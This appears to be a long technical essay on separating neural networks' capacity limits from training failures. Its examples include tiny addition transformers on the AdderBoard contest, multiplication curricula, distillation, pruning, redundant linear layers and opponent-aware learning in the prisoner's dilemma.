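A single success proves that the network has the capacity for the task, even if the method rarely works. Failures don't prove that it lacks the capacity unless there is also a lower bound showing that the task requires a larger network.

A failed search can still be evidence that a network lacks capacity. If the search would find suitable weights with probability s when they exist, its failure multiplies the odds that the network lacks capacity by 1/(1 − s). The odds grow tenfold if s is 0.9, but by only 11% if s is 0.1. One can estimate s by running the same search on tasks that a network of this size can certainly represent, such as reproducing a teacher of the same size. In Safran and Shamir's experiment, about 10% of the 18-neuron students trained to match an 18-neuron teacher avoided spurious minima. A search consisting of ten such runs would therefore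 have an s of about 0.65, and the odds would nearly triple if all ten failed. The less the test tasks resemble the real one, the less reliable the estimate is.

A success refutes a capacity limit only if everything that capacity depends on stayed the same, including the architecture, numerical precision, form of the input and number of processing steps. The refutation also applies only to the accuracy that was checked.

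### Setting the weights by hand

Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. It grew out of a trial in which two AI coding agents tried to train the smallest such model they could. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644.

An AdderBoard model must contain at least one attention layer and write the sum one digit at a time, reading back each digit before it writes the next. The program that runs the model may not contain any steps specific to addition. To qualify, a model must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The test also includes ten extreme cases, because random sums almost never contain the longest carries. A carry travels from the units column through all nine others only if the units digits sum to at least 10 and the digits in each of the other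 columns sum to exactly 9. The probability of this is 0.45 × 0.1⁹, or less than one in two billion.

The contest's trained entries must learn their weights with a generic algorithm, while its hand-coded entries may use weights that someone has worked out from the arithmetic. In April 2026, the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry had 62, and both got every test sum right. Several entrants had earlier seen accuracy drop sharply in models with fewer than about 800 parameters, which looked like a capacity limit. The later entries showed that this was not a limit for transformers in general, but they changed the architecture as well as the training, so it may have been a real limit for the earlier designs.

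Smaller trained and hand-coded models exist. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, March 2026) describes a trained model with 57 parameters that gets all 10,010 test sums right, although AdderBoard's April list did not include it. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, October 2026) reports a hand-coded model with five parameters. An AI agent designed it in eight minutes from the rules alone, and it passed AdderBoard's test program with three different sets of random sums. Ganesan has submitted it to the contest and gives the previous best as six parameters by a disputed count and ten by a strict one.

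The five-parameter model is simple enough to follow. It works from the units column upwards.

1. One attention head finds the two digits a and b in the current column.
2. Another finds the sum s of the two digits in the previous column and the digit o that the model wrote there. If that column produced a carry, s − o is 10, or 9 if a carry had also come into it. If it did not, s − o is 0 or −1. For example, 7 + 8 leaves a written 5, and 15 − 5 = 10.
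3. A sigmoid gate compares (s − o)/3 with 1.5 and outputs a carry c very close to 1 or 0.
4. The model gives each possible digit k the score cos(2π(a + b + c − k)/10) and writes the digit with the highest score. The cosine repeats every ten steps, so a total of 15 selects the digit 5.

The five parameters are the angle 2π/10, the threshold of the gate, a gain of 2 that turns the average of a and b into their sum, and two numbers that make the attention and the gate sharp. Unlike tests on random sums, these steps let anyone verify that the method works for every pair of numbers, apart from rounding.

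### What counts as a parameter

AdderBoard counts each distinct parameter once, however often the model uses it. Learned position encodings count, but fixed sinusoidal ones do not. These rules are open to dispute. After the five-parameter model, another of Ganesan's agents got the count down to one by writing four of the weights into the program as constants. Under Ganesan's stricter count, which includes constants that act as weights, the total is still five. *TinyAdder*, which presents a hand-crafted model with nine parameters, admits to "pushing the rules" by reusing numbers aggressively and generating others with a standard programming function.

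*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* reports that a hand-coded design has 95 nonzero numbers, or 36 if identity matrices do not count. Changing the position encodings and counting more generously could reduce the figure to about 12. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a rival contest with stricter rules, which also count frozen parameters and most stored constants. Under these rules, MicroAdder's total could rise from 57 to 67, because AdderBoard's count excludes its ten frozen position values.

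| Model | Source of the weights | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest trained entry on AdderBoard, April 2026 | Training | 62 |
| MicroAdder, March 2026 | Training | 57 |
| Smallest hand-coded entry on AdderBoard, April 2026 | Calculation | 10 |
| Ganesan, October 2026 | Calculation by an AI agent | 5 |

Zarechnev calls the difference between hand-coded and trained sizes the "discoverability gap". MicroAdder is 1.43 times as large as the biggest of the hand-coded models with 36 to 40 parameters, 5.7 times as large as the ten-parameter entry, and 11.4 times as large as Ganesan's model.

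None of these ratios measures learnability alone, because the models also differ in architecture. The designer of a hand-coded model can shape the architecture around one solution and build much of the method into its fixed parts. Five parameters are enough in Ganesan's architecture, but MicroAdder's might still need 57. A better test would be to train a hand-coded architecture from random weights. If training failed, the problem would certainly be learnability.

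There are good reasons to expect such failures. The 36-parameter design keeps the running sum in a single number, which requires 64-bit precision, and it produces very large output scores. According to *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, training probably could not find this solution, although it might find a related one. Ziming Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, estimated that a network with short convolutions (fixed-width filters that combine neighboring columns) would need only about ten parameters, but the network that learned the task had 181. Liu attributes the difference to training's difficulty in finding weights in the ratio 1 : 10 : 100, which the calculation requires, and to ReLU neurons, which can stop responding altogether.

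### Training the same network differently

MicroAdder also shows how much a change in the training data can matter. Since long carries are rare in random sums, Zarechnev made 80% of the early training examples heavy in carries, then reduced that share to zero on a fixed schedule. A 74-parameter model trained this way learned addition from all three random seeds, while a 75-parameter model had learned it from only about one seed in ten under an earlier curriculum. The earlier curriculum used 30% carry-heavy examples and withdrew them whenever accuracy rose. At higher shares, this rule made training oscillate, because accuracy fell once the examples were withdrawn, and they were then brought back.

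The 75-parameter model represents the ten digits as points on an ellipse, while the 74-parameter model places them on a circle. A circle is a special case of an ellipse, so the larger model can represent everything the smaller one can, and none of the failures at 75 parameters were due to a lack of capacity. But the circle may also have made training easier, so the curriculum may not fully explain the 74-parameter model's success.

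Three seeds are also too few to establish a success rate of 100%. A procedure that works 37% of the time would succeed three times in a row with a probability of about 5%. But if the rate had stayed at 10%, that probability would have been only 0.1%. For the 57-parameter model, Zarechnev lists a single known good seed, which is enough to prove capacity but is weak evidence of learnability.

Zarechnev sometimes concludes more from a failed run than the run can support. With one hidden neuron instead of two in the layer that follows attention, the model got only about 60% of its output symbols right. Zarechnev concluded that detecting carries "genuinely requires two hidden dimensions". That may be true of this architecture, but a failed run cannot show it, and Ganesan's model detects carries with a single gate. In another of Zarechnev's tests, sharing one set of scaling weights among three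 parts of the network failed in a 170-parameter version and then worked in the 74-parameter one. Someone who had stopped after the failure might have concluded that the network needed separate weights.

### Multiplication with two layers

Bai and colleagues kept the network exactly the same in their multiplication experiment. They trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. With standard training, it got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products, because it learned the three lowest digits and the highest one but never the four in between. Increasing the training from 13 passes through the data to 60 made no difference.

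To compute digit k of a product, counting from zero at the units, one adds the relevant products of single digits to the carry from the column before:

ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + rₖ₋₁, summed over all i and j with i + j = k.

The output digit is the remainder when ĉₖ is divided by 10, and the new carry rₖ is ĉₖ/10 rounded down. For 12 × 34, ĉ₀ = 2 × 4 = 8, ĉ₁ = 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 and ĉ₂ = 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. A middle digit of a four-digit product depends on many pairs of digits, and Bai and colleagues found that the failed network had not learned these dependencies.

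The extra loss raised accuracy to 99%. It trained a small linear predictor to estimate ĉₖ from the outputs of two attention heads in the second layer. The predictor isn't used to produce answers and can be removed after training, so it doesn't increase the final network's size.

Bai and colleagues also trained the network with implicit chain of thought, a method from earlier work. At first, each training example contained the whole written calculation between the question and the answer. After each pass through the data, they deleted eight more symbols from the start of the calculation, until only the question and answer remained. The network then got 100% of the test products right. Because it no longer wrote any intermediate steps, the extra capacity that chain of thought can give a transformer cannot explain the result. Its attention patterns show part of its method. The first layer multiplies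 pairs of digits and stores the results at different positions, and the second layer retrieves the relevant ones.

Bai and colleagues report only one learning rate for the failure under standard training, so the result is less general than it may seem. They describe the failed network as stuck in a local optimum. The flat loss curves fit that description, but they could also come from a very long plateau like those seen in training on sparse parity.

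*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyzes a related curriculum on parity. Its example is the parity of 16 bits among 30. A four-level tree can compute this by combining the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. The curriculum trains a four-layer transformer in four stages, each concentrating on one level of the tree. A learner that sees only the final label must find the right set of 16 positions among about 145 million possible sets all at once, whereas the intermediate results break the problem into small steps. The proof uses a modified transformer with some fixed gates, and it rounds numbers so that later stages do not disturb what earlier ones have learned.

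### Changing the input as well

Changing the input format can have an equally large effect, but the effect is harder to interpret. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer with 4.8 million parameters to multiply four-digit numbers without written steps. It got 1% of products right when the digits were written without spaces, and 89%, 80% and 78% across three seeds when a space separated adjacent digits. They ran the format without spaces only once, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

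The spaces added computation without adding parameters, because a transformer does a separate calculation at every position in its input. Satariyan and colleagues found that the network used this extra computation. At the space before each output digit, it held information about the incoming carry. When they replaced that information with a state from another example, the digit often changed to match that example's carry.

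The spaces may make a good solution easier to find by separating the work of predicting a digit from that of representing the previous one. They may also let the network compute something it could not compute in the compact format, so success with spaces does not prove that the network had enough capacity without them. Satariyan and colleagues propose putting spaces only in the question or only in the answer, and trying other filler symbols. The network could also be trained on the compact format with implicit chain of thought. If that worked, it would prove that the spaces were not necessary.

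Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, changes much more. Wei argues that multiplication looks hard because researchers write the numbers as a line of digits and give them to an unsuitable architecture. In Wei's version, a grid already contains the product of every pair of binary digits. A network with 321 parameters repeatedly applies the same update to each cell, based on its immediate neighbors, until the grid stops changing. After training on numbers of two to six bits, it multiplied every tested pair correctly, including pairs of 4,096-bit numbers.

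A very small set of weights can hold the rules of long multiplication once someone has prepared the grid, but this result does not establish what a transformer of a given size can represent, because the architecture and input differ and the number of steps grows with the length of the numbers. The training also differed, since the network saw the correct next state of the grid at every step. Five other designs, including a transformer with 6,625 parameters, learned the single step perfectly but failed when repeating it on larger grids. Wei takes these failures as evidence that the other designs do not suit the task. The failures may also have occurred because training on single steps never penalized errors that build up over many repetitions.

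### Learning from a larger network

Distillation trains a small network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger network that already works (the teacher). These outputs contain more information than the correct answers alone because they include the probability the teacher assigns to each alternative. The student's size does not change.

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), Ba and Caruana tested networks with one wide hidden layer on a speech recognition task. Trained on the correct labels, networks with about 8,000, 50,000 and 400,000 hidden neurons had error rates of 23.1%, 23.0% and 23.6%. A network with three hidden layers reached 21.9%. When Ba and Caruana instead trained the widest network to match the combined outputs of nine convolutional networks, its error fell to 20.0%. Its size and architecture were unchanged, so the higher error came from training on the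 labels rather than from having only one hidden layer.

Later attempts were less successful. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) used distillation on images and tuned each student carefully. Students with few or no convolutional layers were still much less accurate than deeper convolutional ones with a similar number of parameters. Careful tuning makes it more likely that training will find good weights if they exist, so this result is reasonable evidence of a capacity limit, though not proof.

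Distillation also works for learning agents. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained small student networks to imitate large teacher networks that had learned to play Atari video games. Students with about 7% as many parameters as their teachers played roughly as well on average, and students with about 4% as many reached 84% of the teachers' performance. The small networks could therefore represent good strategies. Their task was also easier to learn than the teachers', because they did not have to discover the strategies by trial and error.

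Distillation may help less when ordinary training is long enough. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) studied language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. It found that distillation could reach a given loss with less data or computation, but could not beat ordinary training when both methods had enough data and computation. In that setting, the student could reach a good solution without a teacher, but needed more data or computation to do so.

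A student may fail to match its teacher even when it has the capacity to do so, which makes a failed distillation no better as proof of a capacity limit than any other failed training run. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave some students exactly the same architecture as their teachers. Copying the teacher's weights would have given perfect agreement, but the distilled students' predictions often differed noticeably from the teacher's. They differed even on the inputs used for distillation, so a shortage of examples could not fully explain the disagreement. Stanton and colleagues attributed much of it to the difficulty of optimization.

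### Pruning and the original starting weights

Pruning takes only connections and starting weights from the larger network, not its outputs. Frankle and Carbin pruned whole neurons in their XOR experiment. In the same paper, they removed individual connections from a network that recognizes handwritten digits, reset the remaining weights to their original random values and trained again. The pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy until only about 3% of the weights were left. When the same pruned networks were given new random weights, accuracy began to fall when about 21% of the weights were left.

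Between those two sizes, the same set of connections matched the full network when trained from one set of starting weights and fell short when trained from another. The architecture was identical, so the shortfall was due to training. The result does not apply to an ordinary small network with the same number of weights, because the choice of which connections to keep during pruning already contains information about the task.

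The original starting weights do not always work for larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) found that large image classifiers trained well after pruning only if the remaining weights were reset to their values from shortly after training began. According to *Sign-In to the Lottery*, by Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), knowing which remaining weights should be positive and which negative is enough to train the pruned network well. Methods that prune before any training have difficulty finding those signs, so the large network is still useful for finding them.

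### Starting training at a solution

After finding suitable weights, one can load them into the network and resume ordinary training. Their existence shows that the network has enough capacity, so the results of this training are evidence about the training procedure.

If training starts at a known solution and the weights stay there, the solution is stable under that training procedure, but training may still not reach it from random weights. A 12-neuron student that starts with the weights of its 12-neuron teacher has zero loss and zero gradient, so gradient descent never moves it. Yet more than half of the students that started from random weights ended at spurious minima. Moving the weights slightly away from the solution before training makes the test more informative, because it shows whether training returns to the solution.

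*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes an experiment in which training stayed close to solutions it had not found by itself. The researchers took a trained recurrent network, one that feeds its own state back into itself, and moved its weights step by step to other solutions with different internal properties. When they resumed stochastic gradient descent for 8,000 steps, the loss fell a little further, but the weights moved only a short distance and did not return towards the original solution. The solution that training finds can therefore be one of many stable ones, and the starting point helps determine which.

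If training moves a network's weights away from a working solution, the change in the loss helps to explain why. When the loss falls while performance on the task gets worse, the loss favors something other than doing the task well. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, found this pattern in a small recurrent network for strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. They set the weights by hand so that the network counted the letters, and it was correct on every test string, with up to 1,500 of each letter. The best network they trained first failed at 73 of each letter.

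Lan and colleagues then calculated the loss at nearby weights and found that the correct solution was not a minimum. One possible reason is that no training string had more than 21 a's, so a network could lower its loss by learning that a b always follows the 21st a. The correct network assigns a 70% probability to another a at that point, which raises its loss. Common penalties on large weights did not make the correct solution a minimum. A penalty on the number of bits needed to describe the weights did, but the resulting loss is too jagged for gradient descent.

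Lan and colleagues' conclusion that more training data would not solve the problem seems too strong as a general claim. With enough random strings, the proportions in the data approach the true probabilities, and no network can have a lower average loss than one that predicts those probabilities exactly. But some possible strings will always be longer than any in a finite sample.

When the loss rises as training leaves the solution, the learning rate may be too high. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is 50, a learning rate of 0.01 halves the distance at each step, while a rate of 0.1 quadruples it and moves the weights to the other side of the minimum. In the second case, lowering the learning rate would be enough to keep the solution. Hand-coded solutions with very sharp gates or very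 large outputs may be especially prone to this problem.

Researchers can test how close to a solution training has to begin by starting it at points between random weights and that solution. Stanton and colleagues initialized students with mixtures of random weights and the weights of a teacher with the same architecture, varying the proportions. Students that started close enough to the teacher came to match it almost perfectly, while those that started farther away settled at a higher loss.

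## Tests that add parameters without adding representable functions

A test at a fixed size can show that a small network has enough capacity, but it cannot measure how much extra parameters help training. That requires adding parameters without adding functions the network can represent. In *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) did this by replacing a single linear layer, which has no activation function, with the product of several linear layers.

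### Replacing one matrix with a product

A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W. With three inputs and two outputs, W has six weights. Replacing W with a product BA, where A turns the three inputs into two intermediate values and B turns those into the two outputs, gives the layer 6 + 4 = 10 weights. The layer can still compute exactly the same functions as before, because BA is always a matrix with two rows and three columns, and setting A to W and B to the identity matrix recovers any W. After training, one can multiply B and A together to get an ordinary layer with six weights, a step called folding.

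The product must not have an activation function between its layers. Each intermediate layer must also be at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower (Cohen and Razin, 2024, *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*). With two inputs and two outputs, a single intermediate value would make both outputs multiples of the same number, so the layer could not copy x₁ to one output and x₂ to the other.

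Although the function class is unchanged, gradient descent takes a different path. Suppose a single weight w becomes a product ab, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to w. The slopes with respect to a and b are then bg and ag. A small step with learning rate η changes a by −ηbg and b by −ηag, so it changes the product by about

−η(a² + b²)g,

compared with −ηg for the single weight. If a and b are equal and positive, a² + b² is 2w. The step is therefore 50 times smaller than usual when w is 0.01 and six times larger when w is 3.

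With many inputs and one output, the direction of the step changes too. If the two layers start balanced, the part of the gradient along the current weights counts double. Arora and colleagues compare the combined effect to momentum, which keeps training moving in directions it has already taken, and to a learning rate that adapts during training.

### When redundant layers speed up training

Whether this helps depends on the loss. Suppose two weights start near zero and must reach 10 and 1, and the loss is a quarter of the sum of the fourth powers of their errors. Each weight's gradient is the cube of its error, so the first weight diverges unless the learning rate is below 0.02. At that rate, the second weight removes at most 2% of its remaining error per step. In the product version, steps for both weights are small at first and grow as the first weight approaches 10, which speeds up the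 second. With squared error, this problem doesn't arise because the same learning rate works for both weights.

Arora and colleagues tested this on 2,565 examples of gas-sensor readings with 128 features each. The task has one output, so each intermediate layer needed only one neuron, and each extra layer added only one weight. When they tuned the learning rate for each network, extra layers slightly slowed training with squared error and greatly sped it up with the fourth power of the error. Before tuning, the deeper network had converged faster at a shared learning rate of 0.001, but they did not count this as evidence because the rates were untuned.

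Too many redundant layers can stall training. With starting weights near zero, a four-layer version made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and an eight-layer version still seemed stuck after 100,000. Starting the layers near the identity matrix removed the delay. All these networks could represent the same functions, so a lack of capacity did not cause the delays.

### Expanding layers and folding them back

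To train small networks, ExpandNets (2020) replaces each convolutional layer with several linear ones in sequence, then folds them together after training. According to *DO-Conv* (2020), the method's advantage had been shown only on compact networks. Henig and Giryes (2022), in *Utilizing Excess Resources in Training Neural Networks*, describe ExpandNets as promising on shallow networks but less effective, or even harmful, on deep ones.

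Henig and Giryes instead applied the extra linear layers to the kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, this raised the accuracy of all six networks tested. A small network improved from 57.8% to 59.8% and a much larger one from 80.2% to 81.4%. But adding one more linear layer to each product cut another network's accuracy from 75.9% to 68.2%. The folded networks had the same architecture in both cases, so the drop of nearly eight points came from training.

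In *Are Wider Nets Better Given the Same Number of Parameters?*, Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020) replaced each convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with two linear layers that together had the same expressive power. Accuracy fell well below the original's, so even a product of two layers can reduce accuracy. Henig and Giryes used a similar pair of layers successfully, but they initialized each added layer as the identity and applied ordinary weight decay to the combined weights. Such details may explain the difference.

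Extra parameters can also be added in parallel with existing ones. *LCM-UNet* (2026), a network for outlining skin lesions, trains 540 extra coefficients in additional filters and then adds them into its existing kernels. Under gradient descent, writing a weight w as w₁ + w₂ has the same effect as doubling its learning rate, because each copy moves by −ηg.

The same caution applies to a controller for a four-legged robot in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Quadruped Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2024). It had 708 weights during training and 92 after the researchers summed the copies of each weight. They report that the copies improved learning but show no comparison. Their training method perturbs the weights at random, and the sum of two independently perturbed copies is perturbed √2 times as much as a single weight. Larger perturbations of the original weights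 might therefore have helped as well.

In *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact*, Oh, Lee and Ryu (2026) used folding to repair language models after removing a quarter or half of their layers. In the blocks they retrained, they replaced weight matrices P with D(P + W), where D starts as the identity and W as zero. On a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a quarter of its layers removed, the repaired model kept 86.9% of the original's reasoning performance without the added matrices and 88.9% with them. A more selective version, which also inserted an activation function and gradually removed it before folding, kept 90.2%.

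These gains do not measure the effect of redundant parameters alone. While the temporary activation function was present, the network could compute functions that the folded network could not. Even without it, the additions were not fully redundant, because one of the two retrained blocks had frozen weights that only the additions could change.

In another comparison, Oh and colleagues used distillation from the original model, and the pruned model kept 87.1% of its reasoning performance without the added parameters and 91.8% with them. Folding those parameters in left the same compact architecture, so that architecture can represent the better solution. Limited capacity therefore cannot be why the compact model stopped at 87.1%, although Oh and colleagues attribute poor recovery to limited "representational capacity". Differences in which parts of the model each run trained may have contributed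 to the gain, but they do not affect this conclusion.

### More neurons, the same number of weights

Widening a network normally adds both neurons and weights. Golubeva and colleagues separated the two by widening a network and removing connections at random until it had as many weights as the original. They chose which connections to remove before training and never changed that choice. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on new ImageNet images, where width is the number of filters in the first layer.

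| Width | Weights in the dense network | Dense network | Sparse network with 11.7 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.7 million | 68.0% | – |
| 90 | 22.8 million | 69.1% | 69.6% |
| 128 | 45.7 million | 70.2% | 70.0% |
| 181 | 90.7 million | 70.9% | 70.7% |
| 256 | 180.6 million | 71.9% | 70.5% |

At width 181, widening the network without adding weights gained 2.6 points, compared with 2.9 for the dense network. At width 256, it gained only 2.5 points, compared with 3.9 for the dense network, and accuracy on the training images had also begun to fall. Golubeva and colleagues attribute this to very sparse connections making optimization harder.

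The number of weights therefore explains little of the improvement up to width 181, but capacity might still explain it, because a sparse wide ReLU network can represent different functions from a dense narrow one. For example, with ten inputs and one hidden layer, a network with ten fully connected hidden neurons has 120 weights, counting biases, and so does one with forty hidden neurons that are each connected to one input. The sparse network's output can bend along 40 hyperplanes, compared with 10 for the dense network. But only the dense network can compute max(0, x₁ + … + x₁₀), because the sparse network's output is always a sum of functions of single inputs.

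Golubeva and colleagues addressed this doubt by training networks without an activation function to classify handwritten digits. Each had 3,970 weights and one hidden layer, which ranged in width from 5 to 640 neurons. Accuracy rose from about 90% at width 5 to 92.7% at width 40. The same experiment with ReLU neurons reached 96.3%, at widths of 80 and 160. Since extra neurons add no bends to a linear network, Golubeva and colleagues concluded that greater capacity could not be the only reason for the improvement.

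The narrowest linear network had five hidden neurons and ten outputs, so it was too narrow by Cohen and Razin's condition. Its ten outputs were all linear combinations of five numbers, and widening it removed that restriction. Greater capacity could therefore explain some or all of the linear networks' gain. A cleaner experiment would start with at least ten hidden neurons, enough to represent every linear function from the inputs to the ten outputs. Sparse networks with more neurons could not represent any additional functions, so any gain would have to come from which weights training finds.

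### Tuning each size separately

Reusing a large network's learning rate can handicap a small one, and vice versa. In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Struggle with Large Convolution Kernels*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sharpen enlarged images, using Adam and kernels of different sizes. The highest learning rate that still worked well was 0.002 with 9 × 9 kernels and 0.00025 with 17 × 17 kernels. A rate of 0.001 would suit the smaller kernels and fail with the larger ones, even though a 17 × 17 kernel can represent any 9 × 9 kernel when its outer weights are zero.

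Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. The inputs to a layer are mostly positive, so the gradients of a kernel's weights tend to share a sign and the weights move together. A 9 × 9 kernel has 81 weights and a 17 × 17 kernel has 289, so one step can change the larger kernel's output much more.

Width has a similar effect. Suppose an output neuron computes a weighted sum of n hidden outputs, each positive and about h in size. If Adam moves every output weight by the learning rate η in the same direction, the sum changes by about nηh. Going from 100 to 1,000 hidden neurons makes this change ten times as large, unless the learning rate is reduced by a factor of ten.

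Scaling rules use calculations like this to carry settings from one width to another. The best known, the maximal update parametrization (μP), adjusts each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that one training step changes the layer's outputs by a similar amount at every width. With Adam, the learning rate for the weights between hidden layers is proportional to 1/width, while the rate for the input layer stays the same.

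A scaling rule gives a good starting point for a search at each size, but the search is still needed. The theory behind μP describes very wide networks, and the small network in a capacity test may have only a few neurons. The best weight decay or number of steps may also change with size. A fair comparison uses the same number of trials at each size and extends the search if the best value lies at the edge of the search range. It then repeats the best setting with new random seeds, because the best score from many trials may be partly due to luck.

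Golubeva and colleagues tuned ResNet-18's learning rate for the smallest network, so poor tuning of that network is unlikely to explain the gains from width. Tuning only for that network may, however, have contributed to the decline at the largest widths. On a smaller digit task, they tuned the rate at every width, and the best sparse network was still much wider than the eight-neuron baseline. Its width was close to the roughly 160 neurons that their approximate formula predicts.

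### What a gain or its absence supports

If a failing network succeeds after redundant linear layers are added, the original size was large enough, because those layers can be folded into the original ones to give a network of that size that succeeds. If the network improves but still misses the required accuracy, training was limiting its performance, though its capacity may also be too small. Neither result shows that a wider nonlinear network would succeed for the same reason.

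If adding redundant layers brings no gain, that is much weaker evidence about whether better training could help, because the layers may create training problems of their own. On the image-sharpening task, Ding and colleagues tested a linear expansion with about 50 times as many parameters as the original network. With 13 × 13 kernels, it lowered image quality from 30.52 to 30.04 decibels, where higher is better. They also tried storing each kernel as a mixture of cosine patterns, which changed neither the number of parameters nor the functions the network could represent. This raised quality slightly, to 30.60 decibels. Someone who had tried only the expansion could have wrongly concluded that better training could not improve the network.

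Redundant linear layers also cannot do everything that extra neurons do. On sparse parity, widening a network adds neurons that might start with useful weights, while a linear layer adds none. A redundant layer also cannot help a network escape a spurious local minimum. If W is a local minimum and BA = W, small changes to B and A change their product only slightly, so they cannot lower the loss. A redundant layer might change a 12-neuron student's training path so that it avoids such a minimum, but a student that reached one would still be stuck.

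## How cooperation fails among agents whose networks are large enough

In some games, the strategy needed to sustain cooperation is so simple that almost any network can represent it. If learning agents still fail to cooperate in such a game, a lack of capacity is not the reason.

A reinforcement learning agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and each one's reward depends on what the others do.

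### A cooperative strategy with five numbers

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the rewards in the version that *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses in its experiments, with the row agent's reward first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
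| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns an agent 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does. Yet both agents do better if they cooperate (−1 each) than if they defect (−2 each).

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two agents play many rounds and can respond to what happened earlier. A reward t rounds in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ = 0.96 in these experiments. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last action. An agent that always cooperates against tit-for-tat gets −1 per round. An agent that always defects gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round, a discounted average of −1.92. Cooperating is the best reply, so two tit-for-tat agents are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium.

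Tit-for-tat requires remembering only the other agent's last move. A policy that can respond in any way to the previous round needs five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A single sigmoid neuron can come very close to tit-for-tat. If its input is 1 in the first round or when the other agent has just cooperated, and 0 otherwise, then with a weight of 20 and a bias of −10 it cooperates with a probability above 99.99% when the input is 1 and below 0.01% when the input is 0.

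### Learning that anticipates the other agent

Foerster and colleagues gave their agents exactly these five probabilities to learn. Naive learners followed the gradient of their own expected reward, treating the other agent's policy as fixed. The alternative, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), takes into account that the other agent is about to learn as well. If θ¹ and θ² are the two agents' parameters and V¹ and V² their expected rewards, a LOLA agent tries to increase

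V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η·∇V²

is the other agent's next naive update. The resulting step has two parts. One is the ordinary gradient. The other measures how a change in the agent's policy would alter the other agent's next update, and how much that would affect the agent's own reward.

Each row of the table summarizes 50 training runs in which both agents used the same rule. The agents either calculated their gradients exactly or estimated them from play.

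| Learning rule | Gradients | Tit-for-tat | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exact | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Exact | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive | Estimated | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Estimated | 66.4% | −1.17 |

The rewards are easier to interpret than the tit-for-tat percentages. If a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated throughout, their average reward would have been about −1.8. The actual average was −1.98, the same as if one run in 50 had been cooperative and the other 49 had been constant defection.

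The payoffs explain why naive learners drift towards defection. Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 1 in the current round, and the agent earns 2 more in any round in which the other agent cooperates. Suppose the other agent responds only to the last move, and its probability of cooperating is higher by q after cooperation than after defection. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if 2γq > 1, which requires q > 0.52. Agents whose starting probabilities are all near one half have a much smaller q, so defecting raises each agent's reward. As both learn to defect, q falls further. A LOLA agent has a reason to become more responsive, because this makes cooperation worthwhile for the other agent, whose next update then benefits the LOLA agent.

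This test holds size fixed, like the ones on addition and multiplication. The naive learners and LOLA played the same game with five-parameter policies, and only the learning rule differed. LOLA needs extra information during training, including the other agent's parameters or an estimate of them, but its trained policy is no larger. LOLA's success proves that the naive learners had enough capacity for reciprocal cooperation.

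LOLA can fail for reasons unrelated to capacity. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) kept the five-parameter policies but changed how the parameters determine behavior. The parameter that set an agent's response to being exploited now also shifted its tendency to cooperate in the other four situations, twice as strongly and in the opposite direction. The other parameters can cancel this effect, so the new version can represent exactly the same policies. In a game with slightly different payoffs, LOLA found tit-for-tat in all 20 runs with the original parameters and in none with the new ones. Like adding redundant linear layers, the change affected the path of training but not the function class.

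LOLA also failed more often when a neural network replaced the table of five parameters, especially when the reward for cooperating was low. Zhao and colleagues therefore developed POLA, a method that limits how much each update changes the agent's behavior, rather than how much it changes the parameters. Agents trained with POLA learned tit-for-tat with both tables and networks, and usually with the altered coordinates too. Differences between LOLA agents with different networks may therefore reflect how each update changes behavior, as well as what the networks can represent.

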